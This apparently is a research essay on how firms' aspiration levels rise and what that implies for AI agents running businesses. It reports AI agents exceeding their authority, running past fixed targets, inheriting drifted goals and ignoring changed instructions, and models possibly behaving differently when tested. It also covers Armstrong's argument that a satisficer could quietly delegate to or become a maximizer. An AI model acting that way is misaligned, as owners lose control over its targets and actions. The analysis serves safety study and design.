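Slow updating holds the level down, but only for a time. After 20 years, the slower manager has also accepted most of the increase. Slow updating works best against a short boom. If profit returned to $75,000 after five years, her standard would have reached only about $83,000, compared with more than $94,000 for the faster manager. But her standard would also fall more slowly after the boom. Three years later, it would still be about $81,000, while the faster manager's would have dropped to about $77,400.

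In Greve's simulation of firms in uncertain environments, competition favored firms that were slow to raise their standards. These slow adjusters performed better at every level of uncertainty he tried. When he replaced the worst performers with whichever kind was currently doing best, slow adjusters came to dominate, and stronger selection made this happen faster. A likely reason is that a slow-moving level averages out good and bad luck. A firm that takes one lucky year as its new standard will abandon a sound strategy when its luck returns to normal.

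Greve found that radio stations commonly adjusted their aspiration levels slowly, and more slowly in competitive markets. He inferred this from changes in the stations' formats, so the speed of adjustment is less certain than the pattern of format changes. Slow adjustment is not universal, since the aspiration levels that best explained expansion by Japanese shipbuilders followed the latest results almost completely.

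### Surplus that managers spend or save

Slack can fund experiments and expansion, but it can also go to higher pay, shorter hours or savings. Whether these other uses keep the aspiration level down depends on when the money leaves the accounts.

Suppose the manager's standard is a profit of $60,000, the shop is on course to make $75,000, and each year she moves her standard halfway toward the result. She could spend the extra $15,000 on an assistant and go home at three o'clock, pay it to the owners, or put it in a reserve.

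| Use of the extra $15,000 | Reported profit | Next year's standard | Left to fund expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant, so that she works less | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| An additional payment to the owners | $75,000 | $67,500 | $0 |
| A reserve | $75,000 | $67,500 | $15,000 |

Only hiring the assistant keeps the profit standard from rising, because his wages are a cost and the surplus never appears as profit. Paying the surplus to the owners removes the money for expansion, but the standard still rises. Putting it in reserve only postpones the decision, and seven years of such saving would be enough to buy a $100,000 press.

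The assistant may also cause a drift in which the manager's aspiration level for free time rises instead of the one for profit. After a few years, she may see leaving at three o'clock as normal. If the shop then loses a $15,000 customer, she has to give up her afternoons or report only $45,000, and she may look for more business to avoid both.

Hurst and Pugsley provide indirect evidence that owners trade money for comfort. Besides the founders who wanted control and flexible hours, they cite Barton Hamilton (2000), who found that the median small-business owner earns less over time than he or she would in paid employment. Some of these owners may have overestimated their earnings, and others may have knowingly accepted the loss. Neither finding shows what an owner does with an unexpected surplus. An owner who gave up a salary for free afternoons would plausibly use some of the surplus to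 take more of them, but that is an inference from why people start businesses.

### How much the brakes depend on human motives

Pride, the wish for leisure and the wish to be one's own boss contribute to several of these limits on a target. For each limit, the next table lists the motive behind it and something that could have a similar effect without that motive.

| Brake | Human motive | Possible substitute |
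|---|---|---|
| Wish for a small firm | Control, flexible hours, a manageable workload | Work that is most profitable on a small scale |
| Repeating a successful strategy | Satisfaction and confidence | Specialized equipment, or a rule to repeat whatever met the target |
| Easier comparison | Pride | A weak comparison group that somebody fixed in advance |
| Slow updating | None required | Not needed |
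| Spending or saving the surplus | Leisure and pay | A rule that sends any surplus to the owners or a reserve |

Slow updating depends least on motives, because it follows from the weight a firm gives to its previous aspiration level. Managers may choose that weight out of caution, but a budget formula with the same weight would delay a rise just as long. Self-enhancement depends most on motives, because it involves managers switching to an easier comparison group after a bad year. A fixed group of weak competitors could also produce a low standard, but without that switch.

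Feelings may be only part of why organizations persist with a strategy. In the laboratory, satisfaction, confidence and a reluctance to consult critics helped explain why successful students kept theirs. Audia and colleagues also describe older explanations that don't rely on feelings. An organization may find it cheaper to keep using skills it already has, and its structure may become too rigid to change.

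Human motives can also raise targets. The managers of General Motors had come to expect dominance, and some chief executives could earn larger bonuses by passing $100 million in revenue. Removing every human motive would therefore remove some of the pressure to grow as well as some of the restraints on growth.

A limit on growth that depends on one person's wishes can end as soon as the firm changes hands. If the founder of a printing shop kept it at six employees because she liked to be home by three, a buyer who doesn't care about that can start hiring on the first day. But he may also inherit her old budgets, and if he bases next year's profit target mainly on those, the target will still rise slowly.

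## AI units that set or pursue their own targets

An AI unit is an AI agent, or a group of them, that runs an organizational function with its own results and targets. If the buyer of the printing shop has such a unit manage the shop, human motives, such as a founder's wish to be home by three, no longer limit growth. The unit can draw only on its instructions, its past results and whatever habits the underlying model acquired in training.

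Suppose the new owner repeats the old mandate of $60,000 a year, and the shop earns $75,000. If the unit then treats $70,000 as a bad year, it has raised its aspiration level. It may instead keep $60,000 as its stated target and continue to expand, ignoring a level that has not changed. Or it may start to judge the shop by the number of orders and let profit fall to $50,000 to get more of them, which replaces one goal with another. All three responses could make the shop much larger, but only the first is aspiration adaptation.

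Comparing a year with a profit of $70,000 to one with a profit of $76,000 would help to distinguish three kinds of AI unit. A unit whose aspiration level has risen to $75,000 looks for new business at $70,000 but not at $76,000. A unit that ignores its aspiration level looks for new business at both, and a unit that counts orders responds to orders whatever the profit. Few studies of AI units include such a comparison, so it is easy to mistake one kind for another.

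### An AI chief executive's targets

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a small shop in its offices with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. An agent called Claudius sold snacks and merchandise to the staff. At first it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, when the company added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which could set objectives for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week.

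In one message, the chief executive congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, "208% of target". The message included a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and ended with "Build the empire."

The percentage implies a daily target of about $197. If the chief executive had then raised its target halfway to that day's revenue, the next daily target would have been about $303, while a fixed target would have stayed at $197. Anthropic doesn't trace how the targets moved, so the message is not evidence of upward drift. At $197 a day, the shop would reach the quarterly target of $15,000 in 76 days, so the daily target may have been a share of the quarterly one. The message's figures are also inconsistent. It listed revenue so far as $2,649.20, which leaves $12,350.80 to go, but gave the gap as $12,287.25.

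The agents' talk of an empire is also weak evidence of growth seeking. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", and in one exchange the chief executive announced an infinite pipeline of business across four continents. The shop did expand, to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London, but Anthropic made that decision. It had Claudius open shops in the other cities because employees there had felt left out.

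It is also unclear whether the chief executive's demands had much effect. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its chief executive, and gives more credit to procedures such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

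Anthropic also suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful, which suggests a different way for a firm to start growing. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a paid job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, the chief executive agreed and suggested doing the same for other goods, until a colleague pointed out that American law bans onion futures. In both cases, an employee's remark nearly led the shop into a new activity, even though it had not missed a target.

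### Shops that are still losing money

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna's only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. This mandate is bounded in form, because a profit of one dollar satisfies it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders don't plan a chain of AI-run stores. They want to find out what such agents can and cannot do.

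The store has had little success to which its targets could adapt. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, puts its early loss at about $13,000. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quoted one of the founders as saying that Luna was making a profit. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless he left out setup costs. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that the store had no customers and was losing money fast.

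Luna calculated that the store needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. This level depends on costs rather than past results, so a good month alone would not change it. But expansion would raise it. If another employee cost $150 a day and the store kept half of each sale after paying for the goods, it would need about $800 a day to break even, and so would have to sell more to satisfy the same mandate.

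Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm on Google's Gemini model, with instructions to make it profitable. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in its first month the café took in $5,700 while Mona spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. The purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text that the model can process at once, saying that Mona reordered items when earlier orders dropped out of view. If she is right, the buying was not growth seeking, though an outsider might mistake it for that.

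That kind of forgetting would also limit adaptation. An agent needs some record of past results to base an aspiration level on them. If it loses that record, it has only the mandate in its instructions to go by. Better memory would probably make Mona a better manager, but it would also allow Mona's targets to drift in response to past results.

### Models that ran past a fixed target

The most striking failures to stop at a target come from a much simpler setting. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two older, small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four games about managing quantities. In one game, the model had to keep a level near a target. At each step it chose how much to add, and a random change also moved the level up or down. Each model played each game ten times, for 100 steps each time.

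Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. When they managed two levels, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes pushed one far too high, in some runs only after dozens of sensible steps. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini kept adding to one level, mostly raising the amount by 5 each time, until it was adding 325 in a single step. That level ended 10,978 above its target, and the other ended 3 above.

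The model seems to have ignored its target rather than raised it. If its target had risen to match a result of 400, it would have had no reason to add hundreds more. The feedback also kept penalizing it for exceeding the same target of 100. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose didn't ask the models what they were aiming for, so the data can't rule out a private target that kept rising ahead of the results.

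The scoring complicates the result, because a model earned 1 point for every unit it added, with no upper limit. Whenever a level was more than 10 away from its target, the model also lost 10 points for each unit of the deviation. At step 99 of the extreme run, it earned 325 points for what it added and lost 109,840 for being 10,984 above the target. A model that maximized the total score would have stopped long before. However, the models saw the rewards and penalties separately and never saw a total, so the points for adding may have encouraged them to continue. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave the effect of explicit rewards as an open question, which could be tested by running the game without those points.

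It is also hard to tell how common these failures were. Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected examples from individual runs and reported no aggregate scores, though they published their logs. They say the models succeeded throughout some runs. They tested no newer models, so the results may be weak evidence about the agents companies use now.

In another game, the models could divide up to 10 units per step between two totals. Each total had diminishing returns, and a growing imbalance between them brought a penalty. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into one total from step 11 onward and ended with 1,076 in that total and 154 in the other. It never went back to the neglected total, unlike a firm that attends to its goals in turn. A hint about balance in the instructions improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

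Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions. After a history of adding 25, 30 and 35, the most obvious continuation is 40, whatever the target is. Their other hypotheses include a tendency to fall back on maximizing when in doubt. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but if it is copying, a unit's record of its own behavior would cause runaway growth even if its aspiration level never moved.

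### Units that settled for little

In other experiments, models did too little instead of too much. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, players chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. They received no extra reward for choosing difficult potions or for learning all six.

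People gradually learned several recipes and then practiced them in turn. Most of the models either stuck to a single solution or performed poorly. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed potions correctly more often than people did, but scored lower on a surprise test of all six recipes, apparently because they kept repeating what already worked. Most models also preferred the easy potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, scored nearly perfectly on the test and made choices much closer to those of people.

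Brewing the easiest potion every time fits satisficing, since a satisficer repeats what works, and it counts against the idea that models naturally set themselves harder goals after success. But a player who wanted to maximize the number of successful potions would do the same. The game also reported only success or failure, so players could never exceed a target and had no larger result to adapt to.

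Some models invent a goal when they are given none. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In 7 of 18 runs, the agents set up projects and worked through them in stages. In the others, they investigated their own thinking or developed theories about their own nature. The agents could do little more than store notes and message an operator, so they had little chance to acquire resources or expand.

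A mandate to grow does not guarantee growth. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) simulated a technology company in nine periods from 1990 to 2040, with language models playing its departments, board and internal critic. Its mandate was to become the most important company that each period could produce. In one of four runs, the critic attached numerical conditions to every proposal, such as stopping a project if fewer than 3 of 10 support managers confirmed a problem. The board accepted the conditions every time, and the company ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years without building a product. In the other three runs, the company took on a new identity in every period.

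The frozen company had the highest average score in the six periods that had a historical answer, because the scoring rewarded caution and penalized any use of hindsight. In every run, the judge was the same model as the players. The later runs probably had access to records of the first, so they were not independent. The frozen company shows that an AI unit can stay small under a mandate with no upper limit, but one case can't show that strict critics usually have this effect. The outcome may be due as much to the scoring as to the critic.

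Growth depended on explicit instructions in *MiniCorp*, a simulated online retailer that Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) staffed with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared two versions of the company over 26 weeks. In one version, they told three of the executives to tolerate early advertising losses to build later sales. The executives in the other version received no such guidance.

| | With guidance | Without guidance |
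|---|---|---|
| Advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
| Revenue | about $31,000 | under $200 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

The unguided company hardly advertised, so few customers found its products. It showed no sign of growth seeking, but it had no success that could have raised its aspiration level. One pair of runs is also not enough to show what such companies usually do.

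Agents in the guided company made one kind of improvement without instructions. One of them identified which searches led customers to buy a phone charger and rewrote the product's title to match. Weekly sales of the charger rose from 91 to 189 units. This could be search after success, or 91 units may have been below the agent's aspiration level. Zeng and colleagues don't report an aspiration level for the charger, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

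### Goals that pass from one agent to the next

A unit may also pick up a wrong goal from its predecessor. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. The agents were told to maximize profit, but received news and messages urging them to favor low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini began to favor those companies, while all the newer models kept pursuing profit with only minor fluctuations.

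All the examples of runaway levels that Pihlakas and Kuriakose show also came from GPT-4o mini, so newer models might do better in their games too. This is only a guess, because keeping an open-ended goal under pressure is different from stopping once a bounded goal is met.

Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted from the assigned goal. The newer models could see the full record of its actions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been reliable on their own, generally moved even further from the goal. Models that reason before they answer resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

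In a related test, the instructions called for low emissions at first and for profit after 16 or 32 steps. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini identified profit as the new goal and invested new money to pursue it, but they failed to sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. A shipyard's extra capacity can similarly remain after the goal that led to it has changed.

A buyer of the printing shop could run into the same problem. If the previous AI unit had spent two years chasing orders at the expense of profit, a new unit with the original $60,000 mandate might read its notes and carry on, in which case replacing the model would not restore the mandate. A successor might also pick up a raised aspiration level from a file full of $75,000 targets, but these experiments concerned a change of goal and did not test that.

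Changing an agent's instructions may not be enough to change its target. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited their original instructions to call for low emissions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An agent with a long record of pursuing the old target may need a more conspicuous notice that the target has changed.

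### How often a unit reviews its target

Most human managers set targets once a year or once a quarter. An AI unit can review its target every week with very little effort, and Anthropic's chief executive agent had a target for a single day. If the target rises by the same percentage at each review, it grows much faster when reviews are frequent. The table applies the 5% rise per round from the earlier closed-loop example to a level of $75,000.

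| Reviews | Growth of the level in one year | Level after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5% | $78,750 |
| Quarterly | 22% | about $91,200 |
| Monthly | 80% | about $134,700 |
| Weekly | 12.6-fold | about $948,000 |

These figures assume that results keep pace, rising by 5% between reviews. A printing shop that reviews its target weekly doesn't get 13 times as many opportunities to improve as one that reviews it quarterly, because customers still take weeks to decide and a new press takes months to arrive.

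Suppose instead that results grow by 22% a year however often the unit reviews them. In the long run, its aspiration level also grows by 22% a year, whether reviews are weekly or quarterly, but weekly reviews keep the level closer to results. If the unit closes half the gap at each review, its results stay 10% above its aspiration level with quarterly reviews but only 0.75% above it with weekly ones. A much smaller setback is therefore enough to leave the unit dissatisfied if it reviews weekly.

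An upward push is more sensitive to the review schedule. In the earlier example, where a constant of 5 took the level to 130, the level covers most of that rise in a month with weekly reviews and in a year with quarterly ones. If results keep rising to meet the level, the push adds 20 a year with quarterly reviews and 260 with weekly ones. The constant may be smaller when reviews are more frequent, since a manager who adds $5,000 to a yearly target wouldn't necessarily add $5,000 every week.

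Weekly results can also mislead a unit about what it can sustain. In one test in Zeng and colleagues' simulated market, a product's price fell by 20% for four weeks and then returned to normal. Unit sales were 71% higher during the discount, 31% higher in the four weeks after it and 11% higher in the six weeks after that. Sales stayed higher after the discount because recent sales had improved the product's position in search results.

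Suppose the product normally sells 100 units a week, and the AI unit starts with an aspiration level of 100 and moves it halfway toward actual sales each week. By the end of the discount, the level is about 167. The next week, the unit sells 131 and falls 36 short, although it is still selling 31% more than it would have without the discount. It might respond with repeated discounts. A unit that reviewed sales quarterly would have a single average of about 136 and no shortfall to react to until the following quarter.

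Random variation makes this worse. If it is independent from week to week, it is about 3.6 times as large relative to average sales in weekly figures as in quarterly ones. This does little harm if the aspiration level falls as readily as it rises, but a level that ratchets upward would settle further above the average result with weekly reviews than with quarterly ones.

### An experiment to measure adaptation

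A real firm has only one history, so nobody can observe how its standards would have changed after different results. Zeng and colleagues' simulator saves the state of the company and its market, so researchers can restart from the same point and change a single thing. An experiment on aspiration levels could use this to give identical AI units different histories.

In the printing shop, every copy of the unit would have the same mandate of $60,000 a year. For five years, the experimenter would assign each copy a profit of $60,000, $75,000 or $90,000 at random. In the sixth year, all the copies would earn $70,000, and each would choose whether to pay for a search for new business. The table shows the expected results if an adapting unit's target starts at $60,000 and moves halfway toward its actual profit each year.

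| Profit in the first five years | Unit with a fixed level | Unit with an adapting level | Unit that ignores its level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | No search | No search | Searches |
| $75,000 | No search | About $4,500 short, so it searches | Searches |
| $90,000 | No search | About $19,100 short, so it searches | Searches |

If aspirations adapt, copies in different rows would make different choices. Forecasts based on past profits could produce the same difference, so the experimenter would tell every copy exactly what a search costs and what it can bring in. Past profits would then carry no information about the future, and a maximizer would make the same choice in every row. Some copies should face only searches that cost more than they can bring in. A maximizer would decline these searches, but a unit that seeks growth for its own sake might accept them.

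A few additions would cover the other possibilities:

- Some copies would earn the same profit from twice as many orders. If the number of orders changes their decision to search, they have probably swapped profit for orders.
- Other copies would earn exactly $75,000 for another twenty reviews. A level that settles clearly above $75,000 would reveal an upward push.
- A new unit would take over some of the shops with the old records, and others without them. If only the units with the records search at $70,000, the higher level was in the records.

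Before every result, the experimenter should also ask each unit for its forecast and for the lowest profit it would consider satisfactory. Asking could influence the unit, so the experimenter can instead ask a duplicate made from a saved state and then discard it. The answers could be used to estimate the weights in the updating rule directly, and separately for rises and falls if some copies also have bad years. The experimenter should check the answers against the unit's search decisions, because a model trained to be helpful may repeat the owner's $60,000 regardless of what it does afterward.

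The experiment would need far more runs than existing studies have used. If 25% of copies search after one history and 50% after another, each group needs about 58 copies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Pihlakas and Kuriakose had ten runs per model and game, and Zeng and colleagues compared one guided company with one unguided company. The experimenter should report every run, including those in which nothing happened, and repeat the experiment with several models.

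A model may identify the shop as a test and keep to its mandate more closely than it would in a real business. Lant's management teams had the opposite problem, because optimism had no real consequences in a game. Running the same procedure on the same underlying sales, but with weekly instead of yearly reviews, would at least show whether frequent reviews raise the aspiration level or only make it follow results more closely.

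## Designing an agent or unit that keeps a bounded target

The simplest way to keep an AI unit's target where the owner put it would be to build a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level and no rule for updating it. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that even this design is unsafe, because a satisficer that can modify itself has no reason not to become a maximizer, which would also meet the level.

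### How a satisficer could become a maximizer

The agent in Armstrong's example values paperclips in proportion to their number and is content once it expects nine. If it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected number is nine and it stops. It has no reason to make more or to keep counting the ones it has. The argument that it might still turn into a maximizer has four steps:

1. A maximizer can expect at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position, because a satisficer sometimes passes up the better option.
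2. If the satisficer has a plan that would bring nine paperclips, a maximizer that took over the plan would therefore bring nine or more.
3. For an agent that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.
4. The satisficer accepts any action that brings the expected number to nine, and becoming a maximizer is such an action.

Armstrong concluded that, without exceptionally good rules against this move, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

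Delegating to a second agent differs from upward drift because the unit's aspiration level never moves. In the printing shop, a unit with a mandate of $60,000 could launch a second agent with the instruction to earn as much as possible. If the second agent can expect to earn $90,000, the unit has met its mandate and its level is still $60,000, so an owner who checked the unit's stated target every year would find nothing wrong. Drift needs a run of results and a rule that responds to them, but delegation takes one decision and could happen on the first day.

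BruceyB, a reader of the post, described a case in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target. A game-show contestant wants to expect nine paperclips from a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the nine and take the ten, so she expects 9. The contestant can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximizer before the toss. But she could also meet it by promising to refuse the first prize, which would not affect anything she does after the show.

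### Indifference, undefined behavior and the cost of effort

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for a satisficer that already expects to meet its level. Such an agent is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. That is weak protection, because the agent has no reason to refuse the change. An agent that expects to fall short has a reason to make it. Suppose the unit's own plan would bring in $55,000, which is below its mandate, while a maximizer would meet the mandate by bringing in $90,000. The unit would then do better by its mandate as a maximizer. A mandate that the unit can easily meet is therefore safer than one it can barely meet.

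One could try giving the agent a reason to stay as it is by requiring that its expected result never fall below the level in the future. A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off, since its expectation can't fall if it receives no new information.

Another reply is that a satisficer's behavior is undefined rather than expansionist. The aspiration level determines which options are acceptable but not which of them the agent picks. If the agent takes the first acceptable option it finds, as Simon's house seller did, the outcome depends on the order of the search. Suppose a unit could meet its target either by raising the price of wedding invitations or by launching a profit-maximizing agent. It will do whichever it considers first. The designer can add a rule for choosing among acceptable options, such as preferring the one that changes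 the shop least, but the safety then comes from that rule and not from satisficing.

Effort can also give an agent a reason to stop. One reader proposed a satisficer that values only p − c, where p is the number of paperclips it makes and c is the effort it uses on optimizing. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the n-th adds 0.1n to c, the agent stops at ten. However, this agent still maximizes p − c, so it makes more paperclips when each one takes less effort. If the n-th adds only 0.01n, the agent stops at 100.

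The unit's choice also depends on whose computing it counts as effort. Suppose its own plan takes 40 hours of computing, while launching a maximizer takes one hour, after which the maximizer uses 4,000. The unit launches the maximizer if it tries to save only its own computing, but keeps to its plan if it counts both agents' computing, because launching the maximizer then takes 4,001 hours in total.

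Armstrong made an exception for cases in which others penalize an agent for being a maximizer, and an owner can impose such a penalty. If there is more than a one-third chance that the owner would discover the maximizer and cancel the year's profit, the maximizer's expected profit falls from $90,000 to below $60,000, and delegating to it no longer meets the mandate.

Some readers wanted to build the limit into what the agent values. If N is the number of paperclips, the agent could value min(E[N], 9), which caps the expected number, or E[min(N, 9)], which caps the number in each outcome before averaging. A one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips has an expected value of nine, so it scores 9 by the first formula but only 0.000009 by the second.

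The second formula discourages such gambles, but an agent that follows it still maximizes a capped quantity. It can never be certain that it has nine paperclips, so checking again always raises its score slightly. One participant in the discussion imagined such an agent taking over the universe to verify the count. Another suggested limiting the agent's time and resources, but someone objected that an unfriendly agent could behave well until it received more.

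### A lower and an upper bound

A later post by Armstrong, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), describes a satisficer that must keep its expected utility between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. Becoming a maximizer is no longer always acceptable, because it could push expected utility above r. If the printing shop's unit had to keep expected profit between $60,000 and $65,000, handing the shop to an agent that expects $90,000 would break the rule.

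A lower bound set close to the most an agent can achieve makes it a maximizer again, wherever the upper bound lies. In Armstrong's example, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and its utility is whichever number it chooses. If the bounds lie just below and just above 1/2, it can choose at random, because a random choice averages 1/2. If they lie around 2/3, it has to choose the larger number almost every time, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

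An agent with both a lower and an upper bound may also do better with less information. Suppose it chooses between two random numbers from 0 to 1, its bounds are around 1/2, and it can't help taking the larger number whenever it sees both. It would then average 2/3, so it can stay within its bounds only by choosing without looking. A business unit built this way might avoid market research because the findings would lead it to earn too much.

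Both bounds apply to an average, so they allow extreme outcomes. Suppose a unit tosses a coin to choose between earning nothing and a reckless expansion that earns $125,000. Its expected profit is $62,500, well within its bounds. Armstrong claimed only that such an agent doesn't turn into a maximizer directly, and said the design was not useful in itself. The next day, in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), he described a wider class of agents that maximize f(E(U)), a function of expected utility. If f is highest at $62,500, for example, a higher expected profit is worse for the agent.

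### Passing a target from step to step

An agent with bounds on its final result still needs a way to choose each action. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) developed an algorithm for this in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agent has a model of the world with a finite number of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. It can never return to a state it has left. Each step changes one or more measured quantities, such as money and apples, and the agent doesn't try to maximize any of them.

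The user gives the agent an aspiration set, which contains all the acceptable expected totals. The set must be convex, so that any average of two acceptable totals is also acceptable. For example, the user could ask the agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each.

The agent first calculates which expected totals it can achieve from each state and with each action. It then repeats three operations:

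1. For each candidate action, it shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set fits within what that action can achieve.
2. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the weighted average of their sets lies inside the current set.
3. It draws an action at random with those probabilities, observes the new state and derives a new aspiration set for it.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), from the same research project, works through a simpler version in which the target is a single number. A household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market it can buy three or six apples.

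| Action | Average number of apples it can bring | Target if the robot takes this action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot buys three apples if it walks and gets none if it stays at home, so one option gives too many and the other too few. It can average 2.5 apples by walking with a probability of 5/6.

The robot can also take public transport, which can achieve 2.5 without mixing. That target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so it buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If it arrives too late, its new target is zero. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as instructed.

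The robot's target rises from 2.5 to 3.75 after good luck to make up for its fall to zero after bad luck. Both changes follow from the original instruction, so the rise isn't upward drift. In a firm whose aspiration level adapts, a good year raises the next year's target, and nothing requires a return to the original average.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals will lie in the aspiration set if the world model is correct and the agent starts from a set it can achieve. Having a correct world model is a demanding condition. If public transport actually reaches the market in time on only half of trips, the robot that relies on it brings home an average of 1.875 apples instead of 2.5.

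An agent could meet its target on average and still behave in extreme ways. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent that has to restore the climate, measured by average temperature. It could meet its target by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm avoids this by looking for intermediate actions, and it usually leaves several acceptable candidates. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them to keep results predictable, stay close to a default behavior, or avoid states from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since that could bring back the problems of maximizing.

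A user can also ask for "at least" a certain total, which makes the agent start out as an ordinary satisficer. But as its aspiration sets shrink, their upper ends can drop below the maximum still available, so the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

This does not solve Armstrong's problem, because a unit that never maximizes could still hire a marketing agency that does. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) explains that a rule against maximizing would also have to forbid causing other agents to maximize, which the project left for later.

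The project also assumes that programmers write the decision algorithm, which rules out a single large neural network that learns how to decide. The AI units that now run shops are mostly language models with written instructions, so their target is part of the text they read. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models far exceeded a target given this way.

Tests of the design have been limited. Dima and colleagues' experiments mainly measure how quickly the algorithm finds the reference policies it needs, in random environments with two actions per step. The researchers also mention promising preliminary results with a version that learns. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents a related learning method that prioritizes reaching an aspiration level over maximizing the expected return, and adjusts how widely it explores based on how close it is to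 that level. The paper suggests using the method for tasks such as power control and inventory management, where supply has to stay above a threshold. Success at these tasks would show that an agent can reach a level, but not that it stops once it gets there.

### Who may change the level

An owner who can't change how a model makes decisions can still control the rule that sets its target. If only the owner may change the number, a run of good years can't raise the official target. The drawback is that the target adjusts slowly. With 3% inflation, $60,000 in ten years will buy only what about $44,600 buys today. The owner can avoid this loss by linking the target to a price index, which gives the unit no discretion.

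A compromise is to let the unit set its own targets within limits. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposed such an arrangement. Each agent has a stack of goals, with a fixed set of safety rules at the top, then its founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement goal and the current task. A lower goal may narrow a higher one but not override it. When the owner sets no new goal, the agent may adopt a subgoal without asking, provided that the subgoal:

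- stays within the approved goals;
- requires no new permissions;
- has measurable criteria for success;
- has a limit on time or budget;
- is reversible.

Suppose the printing shop's unit earns $75,000 and proposes that figure as next year's target. The target is measurable, lasts a year, is easy to reverse and needs no new permissions. Whether it stays within the approved goals depends on the owner's wording. If the mandate is "at least $60,000", the unit can adopt $75,000, and then $80,000 the following year on the same grounds. If the mandate is "between $60,000 and $65,000", it can't adopt either figure. These conditions stop upward drift only if the owner has set an upper limit.

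Yang's rule for improving the agents themselves has no such limit. A new version can replace the current one only if it scores better on tests by a set margin. If the margin is positive, each accepted version raises the standard for the next, much as an upward push does. A failed candidate does little harm, because the old version stays in service. But Yang suggests improving an everyday working agent by maximizing a sum of performance scores, subject to limits on safety and permissions. Each subgoal is bounded, but the process that produces the subgoals can continue indefinitely. Yang proposes this design but reports no implementation, so nobody knows how well the limits would hold.

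### Letting the level fall and recover

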